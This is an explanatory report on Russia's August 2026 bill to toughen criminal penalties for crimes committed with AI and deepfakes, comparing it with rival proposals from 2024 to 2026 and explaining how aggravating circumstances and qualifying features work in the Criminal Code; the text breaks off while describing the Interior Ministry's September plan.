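# Russia's August 2026 bill on tougher criminal penalties for crimes using AI and deepfakes

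## The August 2026 bill and the law it would amend

In August 2026, a bill to toughen criminal penalties for crimes committed with artificial intelligence (AI) and deepfakes reached the State Duma, the lower house of Russia's parliament. A deepfake is a realistic image or recording, made or altered with AI, that shows a person saying or doing something they did not, or shows a person who does not exist. The bill would amend the 1996 Criminal Code, which defines criminal offences in Russia and sets the rules for punishing them.

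Since 2024, deputies, senators, federal investigators and two ministries have put forward plans with much the same aim as the August 2026 bill, but they disagree about the method. Some would allow a heavier sentence for any crime that involves AI, others only for a few named offences such as fraud and slander. The government and the Supreme Court had expressed reservations about similar bills before the August one.

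### What is known about the bill

The evidence for the bill is Ведомости's *В Госдуму внесли проект об ужесточении наказания за дипфейки* (2026), which the Moscow business daily published in its technology news on 12 August. It reports that the bill provides for tougher criminal liability for crimes committed with AI technologies and deepfakes. No confirmed copy of the text is available, and the bill's number, its sponsors, the articles it would amend, the penalties it would set and the argument of its explanatory note are unconfirmed.

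According to the one sentence of news about it, the bill had been submitted, which puts it further along than a draft that an agency is only discussing. Under the Russian constitution, bills can be submitted only by the president, the government, Duma deputies, the upper house (the Federation Council), its individual senators, regional legislatures, and the two highest courts on matters within their own competence. At least one of them must have submitted the August bill. A ministry cannot submit a bill on its own, and neither can the Investigative Committee, the federal agency that investigates serious crimes.

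The words "criminal liability" also mean that the bill would amend the Criminal Code, because the Code requires any new law that creates such liability to become part of it. This helps distinguish the bill from another, reported five days later, that concerns labelling AI content rather than sentencing. On 17 August, according to Парламентская газета's *Контент, созданный фундаментальными моделями ИИ, предложили маркировать* (2026), the deputies Nina Ostanina, Sergei Obukhov, Alexei Kornienko and Mikhail Matveev proposed compulsory labels for content that large general-purpose AI models create or alter. According to the state news agency РИА Новости's *В Госдуму внесли проект о маркировке материалов, созданных с помощью ИИ* (2026), the sponsors are members of the Communist faction, and whoever gives the public access to such models would have to label the content.

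It is unclear how the August bill would work. "Tougher liability" could mean a new general ground for heavier sentences, new clauses for particular offences, or higher penalties in existing articles. The bill's scope is also unclear, since the Vedomosti headline mentions only deepfakes, while the summary also mentions AI technologies in general.

Two earlier proposals are not reliable guides to the August bill's missing details. Deputies of the LDPR, a nationalist party, submitted their own deepfake bill on 14 July. Two weeks later, the Investigative Committee announced a draft on crimes committed with information technology. The timing would allow the August bill to be that draft with a sponsor added, but no confirmed fact connects the two.

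### Deepfakes, and AI without deepfakes

When the LDPR bill was introduced, the Russian government's newspaper, Российская газета, described a deepfake as a very realistic forgery made with AI, in which someone swaps the face in a video, imitates a voice, or fabricates a whole scene where a person does or says something they never did (*В Думу внесен законопроект, по которому дипфейки при совершении преступлений станут отягчающим*, 2026).

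A common fear is a phone call in which a faked version of a mother's voice asks her daughter for money. At a legal forum in St Petersburg in June 2026, Vladimir Vedernikov, who heads the Justice Ministry's department for forensic-science policy, argued that such forgeries make it easier for offenders to pose as someone else and get what they want (Antipov, 2026, *Голос вашей мамы в трубке может быть дипфейком*). According to the report's headline, the ministry proposed stricter punishment, but Vedernikov gave only an opinion about how dangerous such crimes are, with no bill behind it.

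Russian legal writing often replaces the loanword "deepfake" with "identity-substitution technologies". Алихаджиева (2025), in *Перспективы установления уголовной ответственности за совершение преступлений с использованием технологий подмены личности*, uses that phrase for the subject of the 2024 bill, which would add deepfake use to individual offences. The phrase is a little narrow for what lawmakers intend, because the LDPR bill also covers generated people who never existed, such as a fictitious investment adviser, where nobody's identity is substituted.

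Deepfakes and AI overlap only partly. A thief who asks an AI model to write malicious software has used AI without forging a face or voice. The LDPR text covers material made with AI "or other technical means of processing information", according to Парламентская газета's *Использование преступниками дипфейков предложили признать отягчающим обстоятельством* (2026), so a forgery made by hand in ordinary editing software might also count. Whether the August bill could apply to hacking and mass-produced scam letters depends on whether its text covers AI technologies as such or only deepfakes.

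### Two ways to make a sentence heavier

The Criminal Code has two parts. The General Part contains rules that apply to every crime, and the Special Part lists the offences article by article, each with its range of penalties. A rule about deepfakes could go into either part, and much of the Russian debate is about which one it should be.

An aggravating circumstance is a fact, listed in Article 63 of the General Part, that lets a judge choose a heavier sentence within the range already set for the offence. One such circumstance is using an official's uniform or papers to commit a crime. If a swindler wears a borrowed police jacket to collect invented fines, the court convicts him of fraud, as it would any other swindler, and then treats his use of the jacket as an aggravating circumstance when it decides the sentence.

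Judges cannot add to the list of aggravating circumstances in Article 63, although they may extend the Code's list of mitigating circumstances. Making deepfake use an aggravating circumstance in its own right therefore requires an act of parliament.

A qualifying feature is a fact written into a particular offence in the Special Part that moves the case to a part of the article with a higher range of penalties. For example, a thief who breaks into a home faces a harsher part of the theft article than one who steals a wallet in the street. Prosecutors charge the harsher part from the outset, and the judge chooses a sentence within the higher range.

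Under the Article 63 design, a caller who used a cloned voice to commit fraud would be tried for ordinary fraud, and the judge could treat the voice much like the police jacket. If the fraud article made deepfakes a qualifying feature, he would be tried for fraud with a deepfake, a graver form of the crime. A third, less discussed option is to make the use of a deepfake part of the definition of an offence, so that the offence could not exist without it. In its opinion on the LDPR bill, the Supreme Court preferred to address deepfakes within particular offences, by either of the last two methods, rather than through a new entry in Article 63.

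News reports mix up aggravating factors and qualifying features, so headlines are a poor guide to what a proposal would do. In September 2026, *Сенатор Шейкин оценил идею сделать применение ИИ отягчающим фактором при клевете* (2026), an article in parliament's newspaper, Парламентская газета, called AI use an "aggravating factor" in slander in its headline but described a qualifying feature in its text. In July, Российская газета reported that deepfakes would simply add time to a sentence under the LDPR bill, but an entry in Article 63 only gives the judge a reason to impose a higher sentence within the existing limits. Because the terms are used so loosely, the phrase about tougher liability in the August report could refer to either design.

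### From submission to signature

The 1996 law that brought the Criminal Code into force allows sponsors to submit a bill amending the Code only with official opinions from the government and the Supreme Court, a requirement most bills do not face. These written assessments do not bind the Duma, and sponsors can submit a bill even if the opinions are unfavourable. Both opinions on the LDPR bill were unenthusiastic.

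Sponsors therefore have to seek opinions on a draft, often months ahead. The 2024 bill seems to have followed this sequence. *Criminal liability may be introduced in Russia for deepfakes* (2024), from the news site www1.ru, described the draft in early June 2024, citing the newspaper Izvestia. The government issued an opinion on an initiative of this type on 22 July. By 17 September the bill was in the Duma, according to www1.ru's *They Will Fight Back* (2024). The following spring, the government similarly prepared a reply to a deputies' bill that would have added the use of AI to Article 63. In it, the government called the measure premature, according to www1.ru's *«ИИ — ещё не отягчающее»* (2025).

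Парламентская газета reported that when Deputy Prime Minister Dmitry Grigorenko responded to the LDPR bill in 2026, he referred its sponsors to the opinions of 22 July 2024 and 22 August 2025 and told them that the government's position had not changed. If the August bill followed the rules, two opinions on it should also exist, but neither is confirmed. The government seems likely to have repeated its position a fourth time, but this can't be assumed without confirmation.

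A bill can be returned to its sponsors if it lacks the government's opinion. The law firm KKMP tracked two 2025 bills on labelling synthetic video, No. 1069302-8 on the labels themselves and No. 1069331-8 on fines for omitting them, and one was returned for this reason. Neither bill concerned criminal law, but criminal bills go through the same check at the same early stage.

After a bill is submitted, the Duma's speaker sends it to the committee responsible for the subject, which for Criminal Code amendments is normally the committee on state-building and legislation. The committee checks that the papers are in order, and the Duma Council, which runs the chamber's agenda, accepts the bill for consideration or returns it. If the Council accepts the bill, a comment period begins. The committee then recommends that deputies support or reject the bill at its first reading.

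Each of the three readings has its own job:

- At the first reading deputies debate the idea of the bill and vote on whether to take it further.
- Before the second they propose amendments, and the reading itself settles the wording. A bill can change a great deal here.
- At the third they vote on the finished text as a whole.

A federal law needs a majority of all 450 Duma deputies (226 votes), regardless of attendance. The Duma's rules also provide for deputies to consider rival bills on the same question together at first reading and choose between them. This could affect the August 2026 bill because several bills on deepfakes and AI crime are before the Duma.

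The Duma sends a law it has passed to the Federation Council within five days. The upper house can approve it by a majority of its members or reject it, and a criminal law also counts as approved if the chamber has not taken it up within fourteen days. The president then has fourteen days to sign the law or send it back, and two thirds of each chamber can override a refusal. The law takes effect ten days after official publication unless it names another date. The constitution bars any law that increases punishment from applying to acts committed before it came into force, so a deepfake fraud committed in the autumn of 2026 will stay under the old rules even if parliament passes one of these bills the following year.

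The Duma can pass a bill quickly when the government wants it. The government's own bill on support for AI development, which defines the main terms in the field and includes tools to protect people from deepfakes, had passed all three readings by 8 July 2026. (Российская газета's *Госдума приняла закон о поддержке искусственного интеллекта* (2026), published that day, gives the month as June, apparently a slip.) A bill from a few deputies with an unenthusiastic cabinet opinion usually moves much more slowly. The missing names of the August bill's sponsors matter partly for this reason, since they would be the best available clue to its chances.

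### The September election and the bill's position in December 2026

Five weeks after the Ведомости report, Russia elected a new Duma. Unfinished bills carry over from one Duma to the next, and some have become law in a later term. They keep their original numbers, whose final digit marks the term in which they were introduced. The "-8" in the LDPR bill's number, 1288702-8, stands for the eighth Duma, elected in 2021.

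The election did not by itself cancel the August bill or any of the others, but it may have weakened some of them. Sponsors normally present their own bills at first reading, and a sponsor who has lost a seat is badly placed to push for a date. New committees can also recommend that the chamber reject bills they inherited. It is unknown whether either of these things happened to the August bill, and it is hard to guess without the sponsors' names.

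Over the summer, politicians and journalists had expected quick results. Российская газета wrote that the LDPR amendment might take effect as early as September. Илюхин (2026) reported in *Закон об отягчении приговора за преступления с ИИ и VPN могут принять* that Anton Tkachev, first deputy chair of the Duma's committee on information policy, suggested parliament could adopt the Investigative Committee's draft in the autumn, once the new deputies had started work. Tkachev said this before the election, when the Investigative Committee had only just announced the draft.

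By late September the Interior Ministry was working with the Justice Ministry and other agencies on further amendments, which would add a qualifying feature to offences including slander, hacking and malicious software. Artem Sheikin, a senator and first deputy chair of the Federation Council's committee on constitutional legislation, considered the idea broadly justified but put off a final judgement until there was a text to read, Парламентская газета reported. The ministries' work suggests that neither the August bill nor any of its rivals had settled the matter, although a general rule in Article 63 would not have ruled out further changes to individual offences.

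As of December 2026, the August bill's confirmed status is still "submitted", as it was on 12 August. No official opinion, committee decision, vote, rejection or withdrawal has been confirmed.

### The proposals of 2024 to 2026

Several of the entries below were never bills, and three concern AI regulation outside criminal law. They are included because news coverage tends to conflate them with the rest. The Investigative Committee's draft goes well beyond AI. In an interview that the state broadcaster summarised in Вести.Ru's *Бастрыкин предложил ужесточить наказание за преступления с использованием ИИ*, the agency's head, Alexander Bastrykin, described a rule that would also cover virtual private networks, proxy servers and information technology in general. "No vote confirmed" means that the outcome is unknown; deputies may have voted.

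- 4 June 2024: press report of draft amendments on deepfakes in slander, theft, fraud and other articles; forerunner of the 2024 bill.
- 17 September 2024: report of the 2024 bill, No. 718538-8, with a qualifying feature in individual offences; submitted, no vote confirmed.
- April 2025: President Putin's instruction to study whether AI use should be an aggravating circumstance; an instruction, with no bill text.
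- 4 May 2025: report of the deputies' bill to add AI use to Article 63; the government's draft reply called it premature, no vote confirmed.
- November 2025: bills Nos. 1069302-8 and 1069331-8 on labelling synthetic video; outside the Criminal Code, one returned to its sponsors.
- June 2026: Vedernikov's remarks on the danger of deepfake crime; a statement only.
- 8 July 2026: the government's law on support for AI development; passed by the Duma in three readings.
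- 14 July 2026: the LDPR bill, No. 1288702-8, from deputies led by Leonid Slutsky and two senators, adding deepfake use to Article 63; submitted, no vote confirmed.
- 28 July 2026: the Investigative Committee draft, making any use of information technology an aggravating circumstance; announced, no submission confirmed.
- 12 August 2026: report of the August bill, on crimes committed with AI and deepfakes; submitted, with its text and later progress unconfirmed.
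- 17 August 2026: the Communist deputies' bill on labelling AI content; submitted, no vote confirmed.
- 25 September 2026: report of the ministries' amendments, with a qualifying feature for AI use in slander, hacking and malicious software; still in drafting at that date.

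## The case for a heavier sentence in every crime that uses AI

Two of the proposals from the summer of 2026, the LDPR bill and the Investigative Committee draft, would add an entry to Article 63 and so apply to any crime in the Code. Supporters of this approach see a criminal's use of AI as something like the use of a weapon, which makes any offence more dangerous. But the LDPR bill covers forged recordings and images of people, while the Investigative Committee draft covers information technology as a whole, with AI as one example.

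### The LDPR bill

LDPR leader Leonid Slutsky submitted the bill with other deputies from his party and two senators, Yelena Afanasyeva and Vadim Dengin. It concerns offenders who commit a crime using video, audio, images or other audiovisual materials made with AI or other technical means of processing information. The material must also fit one of two situations that the sponsors described to Parlamentskaya Gazeta.

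In the first situation, the material depicts a particular person saying or doing things they never said or did, such as a video call in which a company's director appears to order an urgent payment. In the second, it shows a person whose identity the technology generated, as when a romance scammer sends a victim video greetings from a woman who does not exist.

According to Российская газета, the sponsors argue in their explanatory note that deepfakes are realistic enough for criminals to mislead people and so commit fraud, slander and other crimes, including crimes against public safety. A plea for money is more convincing in a familiar voice than in writing, because the voice seems to confirm who is asking. The offences in the note fall under different chapters of the Code, which is probably why the sponsors preferred a single entry in Article 63 to a string of separate amendments.

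The reported wording does not require a fake to be realistic, however, so a clumsy face swap that fooled nobody would meet the description as well as a perfect one. The government and the Supreme Court raised other objections in their official opinions. The government wanted other laws to deal with deepfakes first, and the Supreme Court preferred changes to particular offences.

### The Investigative Committee draft

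On 25 June 2026 the weekly Аргументы и Факты reported that the Investigative Committee was calling for a change to Article 63 (*СК предложил считать отягчающим фактором использование ИИ при преступлении*, 2026). A month later Alexander Bastrykin, the committee's head, gave the news agency Interfax the proposed wording. The new aggravating circumstance would be "committing a crime using information and communication technologies, including artificial intelligence technologies" (*Бастрыкин убежден, что использование ИИ, прокси и VPN для преступника должно быть отягчающим обстоятельством*, 2026).

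In the full interview, which Interfax published as *Александр Бастрыкин* (2026), Bastrykin argued that cheap and widely available technology makes many crimes easier to commit and gives offenders a high degree of anonymity. In his view, AI systems multiply threats ranging from ordinary fraud to terrorism and attacks on critical infrastructure. Yet Russian law has no universal rule that increases liability for any criminal use of such technology and deters people from it.

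He then argued that the rule has to be universal because AI can be used in almost any crime. His examples included murder, driving someone to suicide, sexual offences, terrorism and extremism. Interfax's report of his remarks does not explain how AI would be used in a murder, but a killer could, for example, use a cloned voice to lure a victim to a meeting.

Bastrykin objected to amending offences one at a time because separate amendments would never cover every crime in the Code, and some would need such detailed wording that new technology could soon make them obsolete. He does accept some narrower laws. As Antipov reported in *ИИ станет отягчающим фактором* (2026), Bastrykin thinks the law should develop from the general to the particular, and his agency is also working with ministries on a separate set of bills against deepfakes.

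The agency's caseload may help explain its preference for one broad rule. Bastrykin told Interfax that his investigators had handled 36,600 criminal cases involving information technology in three years. About 9,500 concerned theft, 6,100 economic crime, 4,300 drugs, 2,600 sexual offences and more than 2,000 fraud. The figures cover information technology in general, so they don't show how often AI was involved, but they do show that such cases fall under many parts of the Code.

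Bastrykin is right that the Code lacks a universal rule, but it already sets a higher range of penalties for some crimes when they are committed online, including driving a person to suicide and selling drugs. The Code also bars courts from treating a fact as an aggravating circumstance if that fact is already part of the offence. The new entry might therefore add little or nothing in these cases, and would mainly affect offences whose articles do not mention technology.

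#### VPNs and proxy servers

Much of the press coverage, including Вести.Ru's report, presented the draft as a measure against virtual private networks (VPNs) and proxy servers. Both route a user's traffic through another computer, which can hide the user's IP address or give access to websites that the authorities have blocked.

The wording Bastrykin quoted mentions neither of them. He told Interfax that the law already deals with criminals who use VPNs to reach blocked resources, and Antipov specifies that this is an aggravating circumstance. The draft would still cover more cases than the existing rule, because a VPN is an information and communication technology however it is used. A blackmailer who used one only to hide his address, and never opened a blocked site, would fall under the new wording.

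#### Limits outside the wording

Bastrykin said the rule should apply above all where technology is the main means of achieving the criminal result or greatly multiplies the harm, as in cyberfraud, trade in illegally obtained data and attacks on critical infrastructure. He also tried to reassure people who feared a longer sentence for any crime involving a phone, saying the agency did not intend to increase punishment automatically for every formal use of gadgets or networks. According to Antipov's account, the court would consider the real role of the digital tools in the crime.

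This rule is much narrower than the quoted wording, which doesn't require the technology to be the main means of the crime or to multiply the harm. It is also hard to reconcile with Bastrykin's own argument. He wants the entry because it would cover every act in the Code, including murder, but technology is seldom the main means of killing someone. The full draft may contain a limiting clause that he did not quote. If it doesn't, judges would have to set the limit.

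### Support from Duma deputies

Anton Tkachev, the deputy who expected the Duma to adopt the draft in the autumn, compared AI with weapons most directly. In an interview that Касаткина (2026) reported in *В Госдуме поддержали идею сделать ИИ отягчающим обстоятельством для преступников* for the television channel Звезда, he argued that a pistol is normal in sport shooting but becomes an aggravating circumstance when someone kills with it. He wanted the law to treat AI the same way. He said swindlers were already faking the voices and faces of their victims' relatives, while people increasingly trusted technology without checking the source.

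The comparison has some basis in the Code, since Article 63 already lists the use of weapons, explosives, poisons and specially made technical devices. A general rule about a criminal's tools would therefore not be new. But a loaded gun is dangerous in any crime, because it can kill whether or not the offender planned to fire it. The danger from an AI model depends much more on the task. A swindler gains a new power over a victim by cloning their daughter's voice, but gains very little by asking a chatbot to correct his spelling.

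Tkachev also cited OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, on the approach of a "technological singularity", which Tkachev described as the point when a system becomes superintelligent and fully autonomous. He thought criminals with such a tool would pose a different level of danger. This is a reason to prepare for future systems, but it does little to show that today's AI makes every crime worse. Bastrykin took a more conventional view of responsibility. He held that a person initiates what an AI system does, so investigators must establish that person's motives before deciding which law applies.

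Another deputy, Alexander Tolmachev, focused more on scale. He told Life.ru, in *Нейросеть подпишет приговор* (2026), that digital tools let swindlers handle large amounts of information and work through many victims quickly. On this argument, a caller who once needed an hour for each conversation could leave much of the work to software and approach hundreds of people.

Tolmachev also worried about children, and described offenders who threaten to send forged photographs to a child's friends unless the child hands over their parents' money or obeys other demands. He said offenders also use apparently harmless tools to bully and extort, to drive children to suicide, and to recruit them into illegal schemes, including moving stolen money through the children's bank accounts.

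Both deputies gave assurances that lawful use would not be punished. Tkachev, whose remarks Илюхин reported, pointed out that millions of people use VPNs and neural networks legally every day. The assurance is legally sound, because an aggravating circumstance has no effect until a court has convicted someone of a crime. But the assurance does not help a person who commits a minor offence with an ordinary phone, and lawyers' worries about ordinary users are mostly about how broad the wording is.

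The supporters also disagree about when the use of AI should bring a heavier sentence. Bastrykin would require the technology to have been the main means of the crime or to have multiplied its harm. Tkachev told the news agency TASS that the aggravating circumstance should be the use of technology that helps offenders hide their traces or get around protection. Two months later Senator Artem Sheikin, commenting on the Interior Ministry's narrower plan, suggested to Парламентская газета that deliberate use of AI to enlarge a crime could count as aggravating. He added that the conditions would need precise wording. A thief who used AI only to cover his tracks after a single burglary would meet Tkachev's test but not Sheikin's.

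### What each text would catch

Under the LDPR bill, a court would consider what the recording or image the offender used shows, while under the Investigative Committee draft it would consider only whether the offender used information technology to commit the crime.

Both texts cover more than AI. The LDPR text adds "other technical means", and the investigators' wording puts AI after the word "including", as one example of a larger class. If a court accepts that AI is an information technology, the draft would cover the same crimes without mentioning AI.

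The LDPR's two situations also exclude a good deal. The forged material has to show or imitate a person, which leaves out AI-written text, malicious software and forged scenes with nobody in them. The investigators' wording has no comparable filter. On the wording that the press has reported, the results would be roughly these:

| Case | LDPR bill | Investigative Committee draft |
|---|---|---|
| A swindler plays a recording of a relative's cloned voice over the phone | Yes | Yes |
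| A blackmailer threatens a child with forged photographs of the child | Yes | Yes |
| A romance scammer sends videos of a woman who does not exist | Yes | Yes |
| A thief uses an AI model to write malicious software | No | Yes |
| A gang sends thousands of AI-written scam letters | No | Yes |
| A hoaxer reports a bombing and attaches a generated video of an empty building exploding | No | Yes |
| A killer arranges to meet the victim through a messaging app | No | Yes on the wording, though probably not on Bastrykin's explanation |
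| A swindler shows a victim a printed deepfake that someone else made | Yes | Uncertain |

The last case is a rare one in which the LDPR bill may reach further, because the swindler has used forged material but may not have used any technology himself. A live call with an altered voice clearly involves information technology, but under the LDPR text a court would have to decide whether unrecorded sound is an "audiovisual material".

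The LDPR's bill would not cover the hoax, which is somewhat at odds with the party's own argument. The bill's explanatory note refers to public safety, and a convincing film of an explosion could cause panic whether or not it shows a person. The investigators' text would cover the hoax, but also a great many crimes in which the technology made no difference.

### Whether AI makes every crime worse

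The argument for adding AI use to Article 63 depends on AI making every crime worse. If it made only fraud worse, parliament could deal with that in the fraud article.

Realism comes fairly close to meeting this condition for deepfakes. People mostly use a forged face or voice in a crime to deceive or humiliate someone, and a realistic forgery does both more effectively, whether the offence is fraud, extortion or slander. The LDPR's assumption is therefore plausible for most of the cases its bill would cover, but weaker where the forgery was crude or the victim immediately recognised it as fake.

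The argument from scale applies to fewer crimes, because scale matters a great deal for scam calls but hardly at all for a murder with one victim. The Code also partly accounts for scale already, by raising the penalties for fraud as the sum stolen grows. Tolmachev could reply that when the police catch an offender after three calls, the sum stolen is a poor measure of the harm that was possible with software ready to make ten thousand more. That is a good argument for punishing automated fraud more severely, but it doesn't extend to offences that nobody could automate.

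Tolmachev describes a serious danger to children, but this argument is also limited because Article 63 already allows a heavier sentence when the victim is a young child, whether or not the crime involved AI. Adding AI use to the article's list would give courts a second reason for a heavier sentence in those cases, and would apply equally to crimes with no child involved.

Anonymity is the most general reason, since nearly every offender wants to avoid being caught. But a burglar who wears gloves also hides his traces, and Article 63 does not list wearing gloves as an aggravating circumstance. Supporters would need to show that digital concealment is different in kind, perhaps because it lets an offender in another country work without any real risk of arrest. Even then, the argument would justify a rule about concealment rather than one covering all criminal uses of AI, many of which conceal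 nothing.

The investigators' wording is also a problem because it is so broad. Phones, messaging apps and, increasingly, AI models are part of ordinary life, and therefore of ordinary crime. As more offenders use them, the aggravating circumstance would apply to more cases, until it no longer helped a judge tell a worse crime from a typical one. Bastrykin is probably right, however, that a general phrase will remain applicable for longer than a detailed one.

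Supporters could avoid some of these problems by accepting that AI makes only some crimes worse and letting judges decide which, as Bastrykin's comments about a differentiated approach suggest. Parliament has already written a rule like this for drunkenness. Article 63 lets a court decide whether to count it against an offender, depending on the nature of the crime, its circumstances and the offender's personality. The reported wording of the two AI proposals contains no such clause.

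## The case for heavier penalties in named offences only

If AI makes only some crimes worse, parliament can amend the articles on those crimes and leave the rest of the Criminal Code alone. Courts would then punish a burglary planned with a chatbot as they do now. The Supreme Court recommended this approach in its opinion on the LDPR bill. A deputy and a senator had already tried it in 2024, and the Interior Ministry returned to it in September 2026, but each would name different offences.

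### Whether a small number of cases favours this design

According to Российская газета, the Supreme Court reasoned that few criminal cases have involved AI, so it makes more sense to treat deepfake use as a qualifying feature of particular offences, such as fraud, or as part of an offence's definition, than to add it to Article 63. The Code already has separate articles on fraud involving loans, insurance and electronic payments, so a separate article on deepfake fraud would have precedents.

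The small number of cases does not clearly support this conclusion. Article 63 already includes some unusual circumstances, such as committing a crime during a natural disaster, so rarity alone is no reason to leave deepfakes out. A qualifying feature is also the stronger measure, because it raises the penalty range itself. A parliament with little evidence might be expected to try the milder measure first. It would also have few cases to guide its choice of offences.

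The Court's advice makes more sense as a way to limit mistakes. No Russian court has tested a definition of deepfakes in the Criminal Code. A definition that mistakenly covered ordinary photo editing would affect only fraud cases if it were in the fraud article, but in Article 63 it could affect the sentence for any crime. Supporters of a fraud amendment also have less to prove, since they need to show only that deepfakes make fraud worse.

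This supports starting with fraud if most of the few known cases are frauds, but the reported opinion does not break them down by offence. If the cases were spread across a dozen offences, the case for amending any one of them would be weak, and the Court's argument would be a stronger reason to wait.

Some lawyers would not change the Code at all. The legal scholar L. V. Golovko, quoted in Inna Alikhadzhieva's (Алихаджиева) 2025 article on the 2024 bill, argues that fraud remains fraud whether the offender lies in person, by phone or with a fake video. In his view, existing law has all the tools it needs, and the intelligence behind such crimes is human. He is right that a caller with a cloned voice already commits fraud, but the dispute is mainly about how severely to punish that caller. Two other scholars Alikhadzhieva cites, N. F. Bodrov and A. K. Lebedeva, disagree with him on this and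 consider deepfake crimes more dangerous because offenders make the material to mislead people, and detecting it takes special software or an expert.

### The six offences in the 2024 bill

The deputy Yaroslav Nilov and the senator Alexei Pushkov sponsored the 2024 bill. Nilov was an LDPR deputy, so members of the same party sponsored both designs within two years.

In their explanatory note, which Alikhadzhieva quotes, the sponsors argued that a non-specialist can hardly tell modern forgeries from reality. They focused on faces and voices because criminals most often use these to deceive. They also pointed out that a picture or recording does not always count as biometric data, meaning physical characteristics used to identify someone. A rule that mentioned only biometric data would therefore have missed some forgeries.

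The new feature was the use of the image or voice ("including falsified or artificially created" ones) or the biometric data of the victim or another person. The word "including" meant that genuine images and recordings would have counted too. A thief who opened a sleeping man's banking app by holding the phone to his face would have faced the heavier charge without using any AI. But a romance scammer who sent videos of a woman who does not exist might have escaped it, because an invented woman is not obviously "another person". The LDPR bill takes the opposite approach in both cases, since it requires forged material but covers invented people.

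The bill would have amended six articles:

- **Slander**, which means knowingly spreading false information that damages someone's reputation. A new part of the article would have allowed up to two years in prison, up to three months' arrest (a short, strict form of detention) or a fine of up to 1.5 million rubles.
- **Fraud**, such as persuading a mother to send money by imitating her son's voice. This would also have had a new part, with up to six years in prison or a fine of up to 400,000 rubles among the penalties.
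- **Theft**, for example secretly emptying an account after getting past a bank's face check.
- **Computer fraud**, where the offender takes property by interfering with data or computer systems.
- **Extortion**, such as demanding money under threat of publishing a forged sex video. Here the feature covered only the victim and people close to them.
- **Causing property damage by deception or abuse of trust**, where the victim loses out although the offender takes nothing, for instance by dodging a payment. This version covered a person known to the victim.

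The penalties for slander and fraud come from www1.ru, which gave no figures for the other four offences. For those four, the sponsors would have added the feature to existing provisions instead of writing new parts, so the existing penalties would presumably have applied. The Code already allowed up to two years in prison for slander spread publicly online, so the new part would not have raised the maximum prison term for the most likely kind of deepfake slander.

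www1.ru reported that the government asked the sponsors to revise the bill because other legislation did not yet regulate identity-substitution technologies. No vote on it has been confirmed, and it seems not to have become law, since in July 2026 the Supreme Court was still recommending adding a deepfake feature to offences such as fraud.

### What Alikhadzhieva found wrong with the bill

Alikhadzhieva supports heavier punishment for crimes committed with deepfakes but doubts that a list of offences can provide it. Her main objection is that the bill covers six offences and leaves out plainly more dangerous ones. She lists forty articles covering crimes that a deepfake could help someone commit, including all six in the bill.

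Pornography is probably the most serious omission. She cites an estimate by the company Home Security Heroes that pornography made up 98% of all deepfakes in 2023. The figure measures online material and is little guide to the number of crimes, but it suggests that the sponsors concentrated on money and overlooked the most common use of the technology. The amended extortion article would have covered a man who put a colleague's face into a pornographic video and demanded money from her, but if he simply distributed the video, the bill would not have raised the penalty under the pornography articles.

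The slander amendment has a similar gap. The Code covers slander of judges, jurors, prosecutors and investigators in a separate article, which the bill did not amend. Using a deepfake would therefore have made slander of a neighbour a graver form of the offence, but not slander of a judge in connection with a trial.

Her other examples include:

- a forged video of a chief executive announcing bankruptcy, released to move the share price;
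- a call in the cloned voice of a company's IT director, made to obtain access to its network;
- a passport photograph that merges two faces, so that more than one person can pass as the holder;
- fabricated footage of soldiers shooting civilians, meant to stir up hatred.

Some of her other examples are weaker. To show that deepfakes could help drive someone to suicide, she describes a mother in Pennsylvania accused of faking videos of her daughter's cheerleading rivals and urging the girls to kill themselves. Prosecutors later dropped the claim that the videos were deepfakes. Her copyright example is a YouTube clip of the rapper Jay-Z's cloned voice reciting *Hamlet*. His company objected, but it is hard to see why cloning his voice would justify a longer prison sentence.

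Alikhadzhieva also criticises the drafting, asking why the sponsors mentioned people close to the victim under extortion but not under fraud, where criminals often imitate relatives. The fraud wording does cover relatives, however, because it refers to "another person". The inconsistency would have mattered more for extortion. The extortion wording would not have covered a blackmailer who frightened a stranger with the cloned voice of a real police officer, since the officer is neither the victim nor someone close to them.

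She finds the phrase "falsified or artificially created" unclear because the two terms seem to mean the same thing in a deepfake. She also says "image or voice" should read "image and (or) voice", although "or" already covers someone who uses both. Her point that the bill overlaps with another offence is more substantial. In late 2024, after the sponsors had submitted their bill, a new Article 272.1 made it a crime to use unlawfully obtained computer data about people. A fraudster who used stolen recordings might then have come under both rules, and courts would have needed a way to choose between them.

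Most of these faults could be corrected before a second reading, but keeping the list up to date is a more lasting problem. Alikhadzhieva expects criminals to find new uses for deepfakes faster than parliament can add offences. Crimes committed before an offence is added would not carry the heavier penalty, because a harsher law does not apply retroactively.

She proposes adding an entry to Article 63 for crimes committed using personal data, including data falsified with machine learning or AI. This would close the gaps between offences, but it is much broader than the problem she describes. Names and phone numbers are personal data, so the entry would cover a swindler who forged nothing but rang people from a stolen customer list, along with many other ordinary criminals. Her forty articles are good evidence that the 2024 list was too short, but they do not justify a rule that covers every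 crime that uses personal data.

### The person who makes the deepfake, the organiser and the caller

Vladimir Vedernikov of the Justice Ministry argued in June 2026 that deepfakes make crimes more dangerous. He did not choose between Article 63 and named offences, at least in Antipov's account, but his reasoning fits named offences better because it concerns deception and would hardly apply to an assault.

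Vedernikov also said that everyone involved should be liable if they shared a common intent. That includes the person who made the deepfake, the organisers, the person who deceived the victim and those who profited. The severity of each person's liability would depend on their role.

The Code's general rules on complicity already work similarly. Someone who clones a voice knowing that a gang will use it to demand money helps to commit the crime, even if he never speaks to a victim. The caller who carries out the deception is the perpetrator, and an organiser is liable even without handling the recording.

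Shared intent is difficult to judge in some cases. A freelancer who produces a voice clone for what he believes is a birthday joke has not joined a fraud. A seller who makes clones for anyone and asks no questions is a harder case, because he may suspect that some customers are fraudsters without knowing about any particular crime.

A qualifying feature would complicate group cases, because under the Code participants are not responsible for what a perpetrator did beyond their common intent. Suppose a courier collects cash for a gang, knowing that it comes from fraud but not that the caller used a cloned voice. The caller could be convicted of fraud with a deepfake and the courier of ordinary fraud. Lawmakers could leave this to the general rules, but courts would have to establish what each member of the gang knew.

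Antipov points out that investigators can usually find the person who called the victim or received the money more easily than the people who prepared the forgery and shared out the proceeds. A heavier penalty could therefore fall mostly on callers, who may be the easiest gang members to replace.

### Slander, hacking and malicious software

The Interior Ministry's plan became public on 24 September 2026. Sergei Kalinin, first deputy head of the ministry's department for fighting the criminal use of information technology, told TASS that AI use should increase liability for slander, creating malicious programs and unlawful access to information (Lenta.ru, *В МВД предложили сделать использование ИИ отягчающим обстоятельством при клевете*, 2026).

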